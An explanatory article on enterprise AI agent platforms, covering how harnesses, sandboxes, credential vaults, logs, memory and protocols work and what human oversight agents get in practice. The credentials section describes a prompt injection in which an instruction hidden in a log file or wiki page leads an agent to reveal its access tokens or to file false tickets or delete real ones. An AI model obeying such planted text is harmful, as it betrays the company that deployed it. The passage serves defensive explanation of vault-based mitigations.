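# Enterprise AI agent platforms: how people and agents share multi-step work, and what oversight it needs

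## What is an enterprise agent platform?

An enterprise agent platform is software that a company uses to create, run, connect and manage AI agents. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that works on a task through other software. It plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and repeats until the task ends. Companies use agents to answer customers, prepare accounts, fix code and research sales leads. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Salesforce all sell products in this category, but what the products do differs considerably.

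### The loop, the model and the harness

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, define an agent as a system that repeatedly plans how to make progress, acts with the tools available to it and observes the outcome. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent, however good its model is. The loop lets the system change course. If a search returns nothing, for example, the system can take that into account in its next plan. They say a system "plans" only in the sense that it produces output we would call planning if it came from a human.

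The model produces text, and the harness is the ordinary software around it that acts on that text. Given the task and the history so far, the model writes out what should happen next. This is often a tool call, which is a request to another program, such as one to fetch a purchase order. The harness carries out the request, returns the result to the model as more text and starts the next turn. Because every action goes through the harness, a company can also use it to make the agent wait for a person's approval. Reid and colleagues use a separate term, "scaffold", for the software that supplies particular tools and memory, but OpenAI and Anthropic generally use "harness" for all of it.

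It is hard to tell how much the harness affects results, because the numbers come from interested parties. *Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's launch page for the service of that name, reports a gain of "up to 10 points" in task success over a standard prompting loop, the best case in internal tests on generating structured files. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) quotes the technology chief of a customer, Ciridae, as saying that its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 after it switched to OpenAI's harness, though other things may have changed at the same time. Some improvement is believable, since a model that gets the right piece of its own history at the right moment should finish more tasks.

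### One invoice, handled three ways

Suppose a supplier bills a company for 120 chairs and the purchase order says 100.

A clerk using a chatbot pastes in both documents and asks what is wrong. The chatbot points out the twenty extra chairs and drafts an email asking the supplier about them. The clerk still has to ring the warehouse, send the email and correct the ledger.

In a structured workflow, the company fixes the sequence of steps in advance. A model reads the quantities and prices off the invoice, ordinary code compares them with the order, and any difference above, say, two per cent sends the invoice to a queue for a person to review. The model does one step and does not choose what happens next. Every mismatch takes the same route, which makes the process easy to test and audit, but a case the designer didn't anticipate ends up in the same queue as all the others.

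An agent instead gets the goal of finding out why the two documents differ and proposing a fix. It fetches the order, confirms the gap, and queries the warehouse system, which shows that 120 chairs arrived. That suggests somebody agreed to the larger number, so the agent searches the buyer's correspondence and finds a message accepting 20 more at the same price. It drafts an amendment to the order, and the harness then pauses because this company requires a person to approve changes to orders. If the warehouse had counted only 100 chairs, the agent would have queried the supplier next. Nobody had to write down either branch in advance, so nobody has tested the route the agent took, and the message it found might have concerned a different order.

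*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the nearest real case, an agent that OpenAI's own accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end close, including journal entries and balance sheet reconciliations. The agent finishes in minutes and produces workpapers with the underlying inputs and control totals, so that a reviewer can check that nothing is missing. OpenAI does not report what share of those workpapers reviewers had to correct.

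In products, the distinction between workflows and agents is less clear. To make a workspace agent, a user describes a process that the team often repeats, and ChatGPT turns it into defined steps with tools attached. The result is somewhere between a workflow and an agent. Anthropic's agent service also supports plain prompt-and-response workflows for customers who want tighter control. The case for an agent is strongest when there are too many possible questions to list. One customer of Claude Managed Agents recalled that it previously had to anticipate every question its users might ask and build a tool or workflow for each. By contrast, a workflow is probably enough for a company whose invoice mismatches fall into four known kinds.

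### Why a company with many agents wants a platform

The invoice agent needs connections to the order system, the warehouse and the mail server, and credentials for each. It also needs a computer to run on, preferably one isolated from the company's other systems. Something has to save its progress in case a session (one run of the agent on one task) breaks off halfway, and somebody may later want a record of what the agent did. Anthropic estimates that building all this takes months of engineering before users see anything, but it sells a way to avoid that work, so its estimate is unlikely to be too low.

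A second agent needs most of the same setup. Twenty agents that each connect to ten systems need up to two hundred connections, each with a credential that a person must grant and eventually revoke. If the company instead connects each system once to a shared platform, it maintains ten connections and twenty sets of permissions.

Fidji Simo, the head of OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that she had to assess hundreds of AI vendors when she ran the grocery delivery company Instacart (Fortune, 2026). Her teams then spent months integrating the tools they chose, but the tools still did not work together: "we were just reinforcing silos upon silos". OpenAI (2026) described the same problem when it launched its platform, Frontier, saying that each agent is isolated in what it can see and do, so a new one can add complexity instead of helping. Simo was selling Frontier when she told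 this story, but companies made the same complaint about business software long before there were agents, so it probably applies to agents too.

Enterprise agents pose a management problem as well as a technical one. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that one department's agent may be useful to another department that doesn't know it exists, and that agents from different departments may duplicate each other's work or conflict with each other. These problems are easy to miss without a shared view of all the agents.

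A company that hands over the loop to a vendor gives up some independence. Anthropic builds its managed harness for its own model, Claude, so a customer cannot simply put another firm's model into it. OpenAI reduces this dependence a little by publishing its harness code for developers to inspect. The argument for accepting the dependence is that each new model tends to require changes to a home-made harness, and both vendors offer to take over that work.

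### From Agentforce to the Agents API

Large business-software firms entered the market first. In autumn 2024 Salesforce launched Agentforce, whose agents work on a company's customer records, and Microsoft began to let customers build autonomous agents in its Copilot Studio. A year later, in October 2025 alone, Google, Salesforce and OpenAI all announced major agent releases (Incera and Johnston, 2025, *Generative AI Digest*, S&P Global). Salesforce's ambitions for Agentforce had also grown, and TechInformed quotes one of its executives calling it an "operating system for humans and agents".

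OpenAI announced Frontier on 5 February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* highlighted four features: an identity and permissions for each agent, tools to evaluate its work, shared access to business data, and a place for agents to run. Axios also wrote that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier, but OpenAI's own announcement named six companies "among the first to adopt" it and said dozens had piloted the approach. Later that month, OpenAI made Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier (OpenAI, 2026).

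Anthropic followed in April with Claude Managed Agents, in public beta. It charges $0.08 per hour while a session is running, on top of the usual model price. In the same month OpenAI previewed workspace agents, which a team builds once and shares in ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack, and it has since made them generally available. Microsoft put Agent 365 on general sale in May. It had shown the product in November 2025, which is presumably why *Management for Agents* dates the release to a few months before Frontier. On 10 September OpenAI opened the Agents API in public beta. A developer specifies the task, model, tools and computing environment in a single request, and OpenAI runs the harness, charging only for the model and tools used. In two years, the vendors had gone from selling agents inside their own applications to renting out the infrastructure for anyone to run agents in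 theirs.

In February OpenAI promised to make Frontier more broadly available "over the next few months", but it does not appear to have announced a general release since. The best evidence of real use comes from HP, the computer maker, which began testing the platform in February. At the end of June, HP decided to move from pilots to wider use, partly to see which agents are running and how their actions are governed (OpenAI, 2026). In a joint statement covered by CIO Dive, the companies described HP as one of the first enterprises to adopt the platform at scale. This was nearly five months after launch, which suggests that few others had adopted it at scale by then.

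OpenAI's launch announcement for Frontier listed its Atlas web browser, ChatGPT and ordinary business applications as places where staff could use the platform's agents. OpenAI shut Atlas down after ten months, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. Frontier's product page was still up in November, where OpenAI offered the platform together with engineers from the OpenAI Deployment Company, which it set up to embed its specialists with customers. The product menu on OpenAI's *Product News and Updates* that month listed ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and the personal agents called Dots, but not Frontier, though a website menu is weak evidence. OpenAI most likely still sells Frontier to large companies, with engineers included, while smaller customers get workspace agents and the Agents API.

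### Running agents and keeping track of them

Some enterprise agent platforms run agents, some keep track of them, and some do both, a difference that matters for oversight. With Claude Managed Agents and the Agents API, the vendor operates the agent loop and the customer supplies tasks and tools. Bedrock Managed Agents, which AWS built with OpenAI, also manages the loop and the sessions, and can leave hosting to another AWS product. Agent 365 is mainly for tracking agents, with a focus on security and governance, and a company can use it to oversee agents that it built and runs elsewhere. Frontier does both, since it provides its own environment for running agents and also takes in agents from other vendors.

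A platform that runs the loop can hold back a tool call before it takes effect. A tracking product depends on other systems for its records, and it can generally stop an agent only by disabling the agent's account or cutting off its access to data. A company may therefore have a complete list of its agents, each with a named owner, and still be unable to stop one mid-task.

### Capability and reliability

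An agent is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time or nearly every time. Reid and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that reliability is what matters in many settings. Capability has risen fast since late 2024, most of all in software engineering. They treat that field as an exception because a program can check code automatically, so errors surface quickly and developers can train models on the results. Legal work and long-range planning lack such a check, and in planning an early mistake spoils every later step. For the chair invoice, a program can verify that the totals agree, but not that the buyer meant the email as approval.

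The gap matters because errors accumulate across tasks and steps. An agent that handles nine invoices in ten correctly is clearly capable, but it gets about a hundred wrong in a thousand. If its errors fall at random, the chance of ten correct invoices in a row is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Similarly, a single task with twenty steps, each 99 per cent likely to go right, succeeds about 82 per cent of the time. Agents can do somewhat better than this because they can notice a failed step and try again, but only when the failure is visible.

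By July 2026 vendors were also emphasising reliability. OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a product for customer-service agents, arguing that companies no longer need proof that agents can work and that the challenge is "making them reliable enough to do high-value work in production". As evidence, it cited its own English-language phone line, where OpenAI reports that the agent resolves 75 per cent of incoming issues without a person. Because this figure is an average over many different calls, it does not show whether the agent would give the same answer to the same problem twice, or whether it passed the remaining quarter to staff promptly or only after mishandling them.

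Averages also don't show how failures are distributed. One agent might fail on the same tenth of invoices every time, perhaps the handwritten ones, and the company can learn to send those to a clerk. Another might fail unpredictably on one invoice in ten. The models' known weaknesses are partly of this second kind. Reid and colleagues list invented answers, sensitivity to small changes in wording, and misstated confidence. Both agents would get the same test score, but somebody has to check every invoice the second one handles or accept the errors.

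## What happens inside a platform when an agent runs a task?

Anyone who checks an agent's answer needs to know which data the agent read and what it did with that data. The way the platform runs the task determines how much of this the person can find out.

In its Frontier announcement, OpenAI describes an unnamed customer whose engineers spent nearly half their time searching logs, documents and code for the causes of failed hardware tests. Agents now gather this material and propose the most likely cause and a next step. OpenAI reports that this takes a few minutes per failure instead of about four hours, but doesn't say how often the proposed cause is right. In a hypothetical example, a similar company also wants the agent to file a ticket for the engineers who will fix the fault. Overnight, a circuit board has failed a test because its voltage dropped too low.

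### Agent, environment and session

The company first has to set up the agent. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the three main resources of Claude Managed Agents. An agent, in this product, is a configuration that consists of a model, a prompt, tools and the limits on them. An environment is where the agent's code runs, including the installed software and permitted network connections. A session is one run of an agent in an environment.

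The company therefore defines its test-failure agent once, and each failed test starts a new session. Every session gets its own sandbox, an isolated computing space where the agent can run code and edit files, so the files for two boards that fail on the same night don't get mixed up. OpenAI's Agents API uses the same three terms but makes the environment optional, because some agents never need to run code.

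An agent's configuration does nothing until a session starts. If a company says it has 500 agents, some may run thousands of times a day and others may never have run.

An engineer can start the session by typing a request, or the test software can start it automatically when a board fails. While the agent works, the engineer can send it further instructions or interrupt it.

### Reaching the company's data

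The model's training data contain nothing about this board. The test logs are in a data warehouse, the design is in an internal wiki, and earlier failures are in the ticketing tool. The agent needs a connection to each system, and most platforms now offer one through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024.

Under MCP, a small program called a server connects the platform to the ticketing tool. The server lists the actions it offers, such as "create ticket", with a description of each and the inputs it requires. The harness includes this list in the text it gives the model. When the model outputs a "create ticket" request with a title and a description, the harness passes it to the server, which creates the ticket and returns its number. The maker of the ticketing tool has to write the server only once, and any platform that supports MCP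 can use it.

An agent connected to a company's systems still needs to know what the data mean. The same board may appear as "revision C" in the wiki and under a part number in the warehouse. Frontier is meant to solve this with shared business context, a layer that connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. OpenAI calls it a "semantic layer", which in business software usually means a set of agreed definitions for the raw data. With such a layer, every agent can look up which part number belongs to revision C. OpenAI does not explain in its announcement how Frontier builds these definitions or who corrects them.

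Microsoft sells a similar layer called Microsoft IQ. Microsoft's *AI alone won’t change your business. The system running it will* argues that pointing a model at raw information is "inefficient and brittle". That seems right, but a shared layer also spreads any mistakes it contains. If it links revision C to the wrong part number, every agent that investigates this board will read the wrong logs and give answers that agree with the other agents' answers.

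### Why the harness runs outside the sandbox

The agent fetches the failed run and writes a short script to compare it with the last hundred successful ones. The script runs in the sandbox. On Managed Agents, the harness runs outside the sandbox.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's first version put the harness, the sandbox and the session's history in a single container (a sealed-off package of software that runs on a shared machine). If the container failed, the session was lost. If it froze, engineers could not tell from outside whether the fault lay in the harness, the network or the container itself. They could rarely look inside, because the container often also held the customer's data.

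The harness now treats the sandbox as one more tool, sending it a command and getting text back. If the sandbox fails halfway through the comparison, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new sandbox and run the script again. The harness also writes each event to a log stored elsewhere, so if it crashes, a replacement can read the log and continue from the last event.

Recovery of this kind can still repeat an action, which is an old problem in distributed software. Suppose the harness crashes after the ticketing tool has created a ticket but before the confirmation reaches the log. Because the log has no record of the ticket, the agent may file a second one when the replacement harness takes over. A duplicate payment would be worse. The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number so that the receiving system can ignore repeats, but this works only if that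 system supports it.

Separating the two parts also shortens the wait at the start of a session. Previously each session had to wait for its container, even if the agent never ran any code. Now the model can start at once. In Anthropic's own test against its earlier design, the time to first output fell by roughly 60 per cent at the median and by over 90 per cent in the slowest cases (the 95th percentile). The company gives no times in seconds. A shorter wait for the first words is valuable in a chat with a customer, but it makes little difference to an investigation that takes ten minutes.

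### Credentials in a vault

The ticketing tool accepts a request only with a valid credential, such as a password or an access token. According to VentureBeat's *Claude agents can finally connect to enterprise APIs without leaking credentials*, the agent carries its tokens in most deployments. Anthropic's single container had the same weakness, because the code the model wrote ran beside the credentials. An attacker could hide an instruction in a log file or wiki page (a prompt injection) telling the agent to read out its own settings. With the stolen token, the attacker could start new sessions without any of the original limits.

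Managed Agents now keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. For an MCP connection, a proxy (a program that relays requests) takes the credential from the vault and makes the call. For requests that code in the sandbox sends directly, Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says the sandbox holds only a meaningless placeholder, and the platform swaps in the real secret as the request leaves. An agent that prints its settings therefore reveals only the placeholder. The company using the platform can restrict the swap to addresses it lists. OpenAI uses the same placeholder method in the sandboxes it hosts.

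The method has a gap because some services exchange the stored secret for a temporary token and return that token to the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises customers to make the exchange themselves and put the resulting token in the vault.

A vault also doesn't limit how the agent uses its access. An agent that follows a planted instruction can't leak the ticketing credential, but it can still file false tickets, or delete real ones if the credential allows that. Using a vault doesn't settle what the credential should allow or whether it should belong to the agent or to an employee.

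When a company removes a credential from the vault on Anthropic's platform, the change takes effect in sessions that are already running, because Anthropic rechecks credentials periodically. On OpenAI's platform, deleting a stored credential neither stops a running session nor cancels the token with the service that issued it, so a company that needs to halt an agent quickly has to do both itself.

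### What the log records

By the time the agent has a diagnosis, the log contains every model call, tool call and result. The log is append-only, so the platform can add entries but does not alter earlier ones. Anthropic's console displays the session as a timeline, where an engineer can open any step to see which test runs the agent fetched, what its script did with them and what came back.

The log also helps the agent. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long investigation produces more than that. The harness then has to summarise or drop earlier material, and nobody can be sure which details will be needed later. If a voltage reading from the first minute turns out to be decisive, the harness can retrieve it because the log keeps the original material.

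A reviewer may therefore see more in the log than the model had in its context at a given step. If the agent ignores a warning that was logged an hour earlier, the harness may have dropped the warning from the context by then.

The logs also record little about some actions. A command that runs a script is a single tool call, even if the script changes forty files, so a reviewer has to read the code or inspect the files to find out what changed. Although the logs are append-only, Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* says customers can delete sessions at any time, so a company that relies on these logs as evidence needs its own rule about who may delete them.

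### Grading and memory

Before the agent files its ticket, the platform can check the draft. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced outcomes, a feature in which the customer writes a rubric describing a good result. This company's rubric might require the ticket to name the failing component, cite the relevant log lines and rule out a fault in the test equipment. A separate grader, which doesn't see the agent's reasoning, compares the draft with the rubric and lists what is missing, and the agent then tries again.

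At launch, Anthropic said this feature raised task success by up to 10 points, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The grader can easily check the rubric's requirement that the ticket cite log lines. Judging whether the low voltage caused the failure or was a symptom of something else is much harder, and may require another test on the board.

By default, the agent starts each session without what it learned in earlier ones. A company can change this by attaching a memory store, which Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes as a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the sandbox. The agent reads and edits these documents like any other files. After this case, it might write down that the board's voltage sensor reads low when cold. The company can also attach a read-only store, for example one with its testing standards.

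Anthropic is also previewing "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful habits, then revises the memory. Customers can choose to approve the changes first. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, but it does not give the starting rate.

Memory can also make an error last. If the sensor was fine and the board really did have a power fault, the note will mislead the agent each time a similar board fails. The platform saves a version of the memory each time it changes, so an engineer can trace the note to a session and undo the change. But the platform may delete old versions after 30 days, so a company that wants a longer history has to export it.

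### Agent2Agent, and what the protocols leave out

According to the ticket, the fault lies in a power chip from an outside supplier, which has its own agent for warranty claims. MCP was designed for tools. In April 2025, Google published a separate standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), for work between agents. The supplier's agent has a public description, called an agent card, that lists what it can do and how to reach it. The company's agent sends it a task, and the supplier's agent reports that it is working, needs more information or has finished. Agents on the same platform can usually pass work to each other through the platform's own harness, without A2A.

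Under A2A, neither side has to reveal its prompts, tools or internal steps. Suppliers will want that privacy, but it leaves each company with a record of only its own work on the claim.

In *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), IBM researchers Steinder and Franke argue that the gap is general. They write that today's frameworks and protocols, including MCP and A2A, do not define what a platform must guarantee. MCP, for example, standardises communication but not how to make an agent's work reliable, safe or observable. They want the industry to agree on a common set of guarantees, as it once did for operating systems, so that the platform can "enforce what the agent's prompts can only request".

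An MCP server can require a credential and refuse a request, but MCP has no central place for a company to set a rule that applies in every system, such as allowing an agent to create tickets but never delete them. Each server can therefore apply different rules. Each may also keep its own log in its own format, or keep no log at all. Platforms add central permissions and a common log, but these cover only the calls that go through the platform.

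### Where agents run and who controls the harness

Platforms differ in how much of this system customers can run themselves. Microsoft is a useful comparison with the AI developers because many companies already use its business software. In a small VentureBeat survey in February, 38.6 per cent of 70 organisations used Microsoft's tools for coordinating agents, compared with 25.7 per cent for OpenAI's. Microsoft's service for running agents is called Foundry.

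| Platform | Where agents run | Who controls the harness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Frontier | The customer's machines, its cloud or OpenAI's servers | Varies, since Frontier accepts agents from other vendors |
| Claude Managed Agents | The loop on Anthropic's servers, the sandbox there or with the customer; everything with the customer in a private beta | Anthropic develops it and, outside the beta, runs it |
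| OpenAI Agents API | The loop on OpenAI's servers, the sandbox there, with the customer or with a partner firm | OpenAI runs it, and the code is public |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft's Foundry service | The customer can choose one, including a rival's or its own |

A company that wants OpenAI's models without its hosted harness can use the Agents SDK, a kit for developers. The loop then runs inside the company's own application, which also controls storage and approvals. OpenAI rates the integration work as "medium" for the SDK and "low" for the Agents API.

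### Dependence on one vendor

When Managed Agents launched in April, VentureBeat warned that customers could become locked in. Anthropic would hold their session data, and their agents would run in an environment the customers did not fully control. A company's instructions might also conflict with behaviour Anthropic had built into the harness.

Running agents without a vendor takes maintenance work. Every, a media and software company, ran dozens of agents on rented machines before it moved to Managed Agents. According to ClawBeat's *Why We Handed Our Agent’s Infrastructure to Anthropic* (2026), Every's engineers kept having to repair crashed agents and renew expired logins.

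A harness also goes out of date. Anthropic found that one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to rush its work as its context window filled up, so it changed the harness to clear the window from time to time. The later Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the fix only added overhead. A vendor can take over this upkeep, but its changes to the harness mean that an agent that passed the company's tests in March may behave differently in June.

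Vendors address the worry about control mainly by letting customers run more of the system. Since May, Managed Agents customers have been able to host the sandbox themselves, which keeps the agent's code and files on their own machines. But according to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the inputs and outputs of tool calls still go to Anthropic, because the model has to read them. If the agent's script prints 500 lines of test data, Anthropic receives all 500. Anthropic also keeps the session's transcript until the customer deletes it. OpenAI's equivalent is similarly limited. According to its *Agents API*, even customers who host their own sandbox cannot have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the vendor does not store a customer's data.

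Self-hosting also shifts security work to the customer. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for restricting the sandbox's network access and protecting the key that connects it to Anthropic. The placeholder method for credentials doesn't carry over automatically either. Anthropic's customers have to arrange their own proxy, and OpenAI does not supply vault secrets to self-hosted sandboxes. A company that self-hosts to protect its files could therefore expose its credentials.

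On 12 November, Anthropic went further and announced a private beta in which customers run the whole service, including the harness and the session history (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*, 2026). According to Vonk's *Self-hosted Managed Agents* (2026), existing agents don't need to be rewritten. Claude still runs outside the customer's network, but customers can choose another provider's model instead, according to Cornelißen's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026). The hosted service still runs only Claude, and it is unclear how well a harness tuned for Claude works with other models.

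Customers in the beta also seem to have eight hours to act if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software, according to a report by the technology site The New Stack that Owen (2026) relays in *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you*. A company without engineers on call at night would struggle to meet that deadline.

Open standards are the vendors' other answer, and they help most with tools. Once the ticketing system has an MCP server, the company can easily connect it to a new platform. Prompts and rubrics are plain text and easy to copy, but the agent as a whole is harder to move. Steinder and Franke point out that an agent written for one framework does not run on another, and that one framework's tools cannot audit permissions written for another. The company would have to rebuild those permissions and retest the agent from the start, because the same prompt can produce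 different behaviour with a different model and harness. For an agent that files tickets this might take a few days, but for one that changes financial records the testing could well cost more than the original setup.

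## What work do companies give to agents, and how freely do agents run?

Companies commonly use agents for software changes, customer service, IT support, finance and document processing, and sales. Most published examples come from vendors, who choose customers with good results. Anonymous cases collected by researchers tend to involve more modest systems.

### Five kinds of task

Sentry, which makes software for finding errors in other programs, paired its existing debugging agent with a Claude agent that writes a fix and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that developers can check before adding it to the program. Anthropic, which sells Claude, reports that one engineer built this in weeks instead of months, but doesn't say how many of the fixes Sentry's developers accepted. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), also a vendor's account, reports that engineers at the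 airline Virgin Atlantic now restructure old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks.

Customer-service agents often talk to the public directly, as on OpenAI's phone line, but OpenAI itself reported the success rate for that line. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides more independent evidence from interviews with 20 teams that have agents in use. The interviewers had no ties to those teams, although several firms that sell AI helped fund the research. Two of the teams run voice agents, and their main difficulty is replying fast enough for human conversation.

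Another of these teams uses an agent for IT support. When something breaks, the agent helps engineers work out what happened and writes a bug report for them to review. It can read information about the live systems but cannot change them.

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) gives a finance example from a logistics company that receives more than 100,000 invoices a year, by email, fax and phone, for repairs to its refrigerated trailers. Seven full-time employees used to match the invoices to templates, check them and type the data into the company's financial system. The new system reads each invoice and enters the data itself. To make this work, the company had to tidy up some 750 templates, most of them repetitive, and its experts had to check thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal work. The *Playbook* covers only successful projects,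 and this case study quotes an executive at a technology services company, presumably the one that built the system. From the description, the system is closer to a structured workflow than to an agent that decides for itself what to look up.

OpenAI reports that an unnamed investment company used agents throughout its sales process, which gave salespeople over 90 per cent more time with customers. This is again a vendor's figure, and OpenAI doesn't say how much time they spent with customers before, so the increase could be from ten hours a week to about nineteen, or from one hour to about two. Vendors' cases mostly report time saved, and none of those above gives an error rate.

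### Which work is most common?

The answer depends on what researchers count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which customers use to connect their own software to Claude. Nearly half the calls were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

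The second half of that headline is overstated because sampling by tool call overrepresents coding, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose ten coding sessions involve 100 tool calls each, as the agent reads, edits and tests files, and 250 customer-service sessions involve four calls each. Both kinds of work produce 1,000 calls, so coding makes up half of the sample but less than 4 per cent of the sessions.

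Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) covers 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. A third of the sessions were for business operations, such as reconciling spreadsheets or combining scattered updates into one report, and only 0.8 per cent were for customer support. The sample is biased because developers mostly write code with another Anthropic product, Claude Code, and companies probably build most of their customer-service agents on the API.

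OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August, instead classifies messages that staff at customer companies send. The four counts give very different pictures of how much agent work is technical:

| Data | What counts as one | Share of technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, survey | A system in use, which may belong to several fields | 48 per cent in technology (and 44 per cent in finance and banking) |
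| Anthropic, public API | A tool call | Nearly 50 per cent in software engineering |
| Anthropic, Claude Cowork | A session | 8.7 per cent in software development, 7 per cent in infrastructure |
| OpenAI, enterprise customers | A message to an agent | Nearly 75 per cent in coding and in operating systems or agents |

Software probably leads, at least in the volume of work. Automatic tests make code easy to check, and OpenAI also points to the clear context that a codebase gives an agent. Use is growing faster in other fields, but from a much lower base. Between February and the summer, the number of enterprise customers' legal staff who use Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold for engineers. But *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid contractors, found that the average legal user at a customer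 company got only 1.9 per cent of their AI output from Codex in June and the rest from ordinary ChatGPT.

### Ten steps before a person steps in

How much an agent does before a person gets involved is separate from what it works on. Besides their interviews, Pan and colleagues ran an online survey of people who build agents. They received 306 valid responses and kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. All the data are from April to November 2025.

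Sixty respondents answered the question about steps. In 68 per cent of their systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47 per cent it took fewer than five. Even a random sample of 60 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and this sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through Berkeley events, online communities and their own professional networks. The survey also gives equal weight to a system with a hundred users and one with a million. It is good evidence that short runs were common among people who build agents, but the exact percentages are weak evidence about companies in general.

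Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used structured workflows. One team's system helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step, but it can't skip one or add a fourth. Many systems that companies call agents are therefore only partly agents. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined the agent to a sandbox and ran automated tests before any change reached the live system.

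### Why teams limited autonomy on purpose

Most of these teams could have let their agents run longer. They used some of the strongest models then available, and two thirds of the surveyed systems could take minutes or more to respond. Voice agents are an exception, because every extra step keeps a caller waiting.

The main reason for the limits was reliability, since the risk of an error grows with every step. Stopping early also lets a person correct a mistake before later steps build on it. Teams told the interviewers that errors were more common in more complex tasks, especially when the agent had to combine different kinds of data.

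Teams also found it hard to test an agent that chooses its own steps, because the steps may differ each time. Even for a fixed sequence, a good test needs known correct answers, and three quarters of the interviewed teams had no formal set of them. The insurance system's mistakes show up much later, when an insurer refuses to pay or a patient's treatment is delayed.

Security and compliance rules also limited what agents could do in older business systems. Changing models was another difficulty, because a prompt that worked with one model could fail with its successor. One team kept old models running for this reason. A short, fixed process is easier to recheck after a model change.

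Pan and colleagues conclude that frequent human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle. But their evidence fits equally well with the possibility that the models of 2025 weren't reliable enough and that teams will relax the limits as models improve. The study also can't show that the limits caused the systems' success, because it covers only systems that reached users, not those of teams that limited their agents just as much and failed.

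### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's February study looks at what agents did, whereas Pan and colleagues relied on what agents' builders reported. According to Anthropic, 80 per cent of the sampled tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

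The 73 per cent is probably too high, and Anthropic treats it as an upper bound. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a customer's message can appear in the record because an agent is sorting messages, even though the customer isn't directing the agent. However, a company may review an agent's work later in its own systems, where Anthropic can't see it. And a person who is involved has not necessarily checked that particular action.

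Only 0.8 per cent of calls in this sample took irreversible actions, but that is still about 8,000 calls. At that rate, an agent would take one irreversible action in every 125 calls on average, and a busy agent can make that many in a day. Reversible actions can also do harm. An accountant can correct a wrong ledger entry, but perhaps only after the company has paid the wrong supplier.

Claude also scored the calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Watching an inbox and alerting staff to urgent messages scored 1.7 for risk but 7.5 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest were security tests, but its researchers could not reliably separate tests from real work.

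A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, the opposite of what a cautious manager would want. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic can't check the ten-step finding against its API data, because it has no reliable way to link separate calls into sessions. It can link them in Claude Code, where the researchers measured the length of turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to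 over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled.

The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that it came partly from users learning to trust the tool with bigger tasks, as well as from better models. It also argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That is plausible for code, but long turns are weak evidence for it, because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn and a stuck agent can produce a very long one.

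### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Claude Code at the time asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions.

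Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. New users check each action before the agent takes it, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

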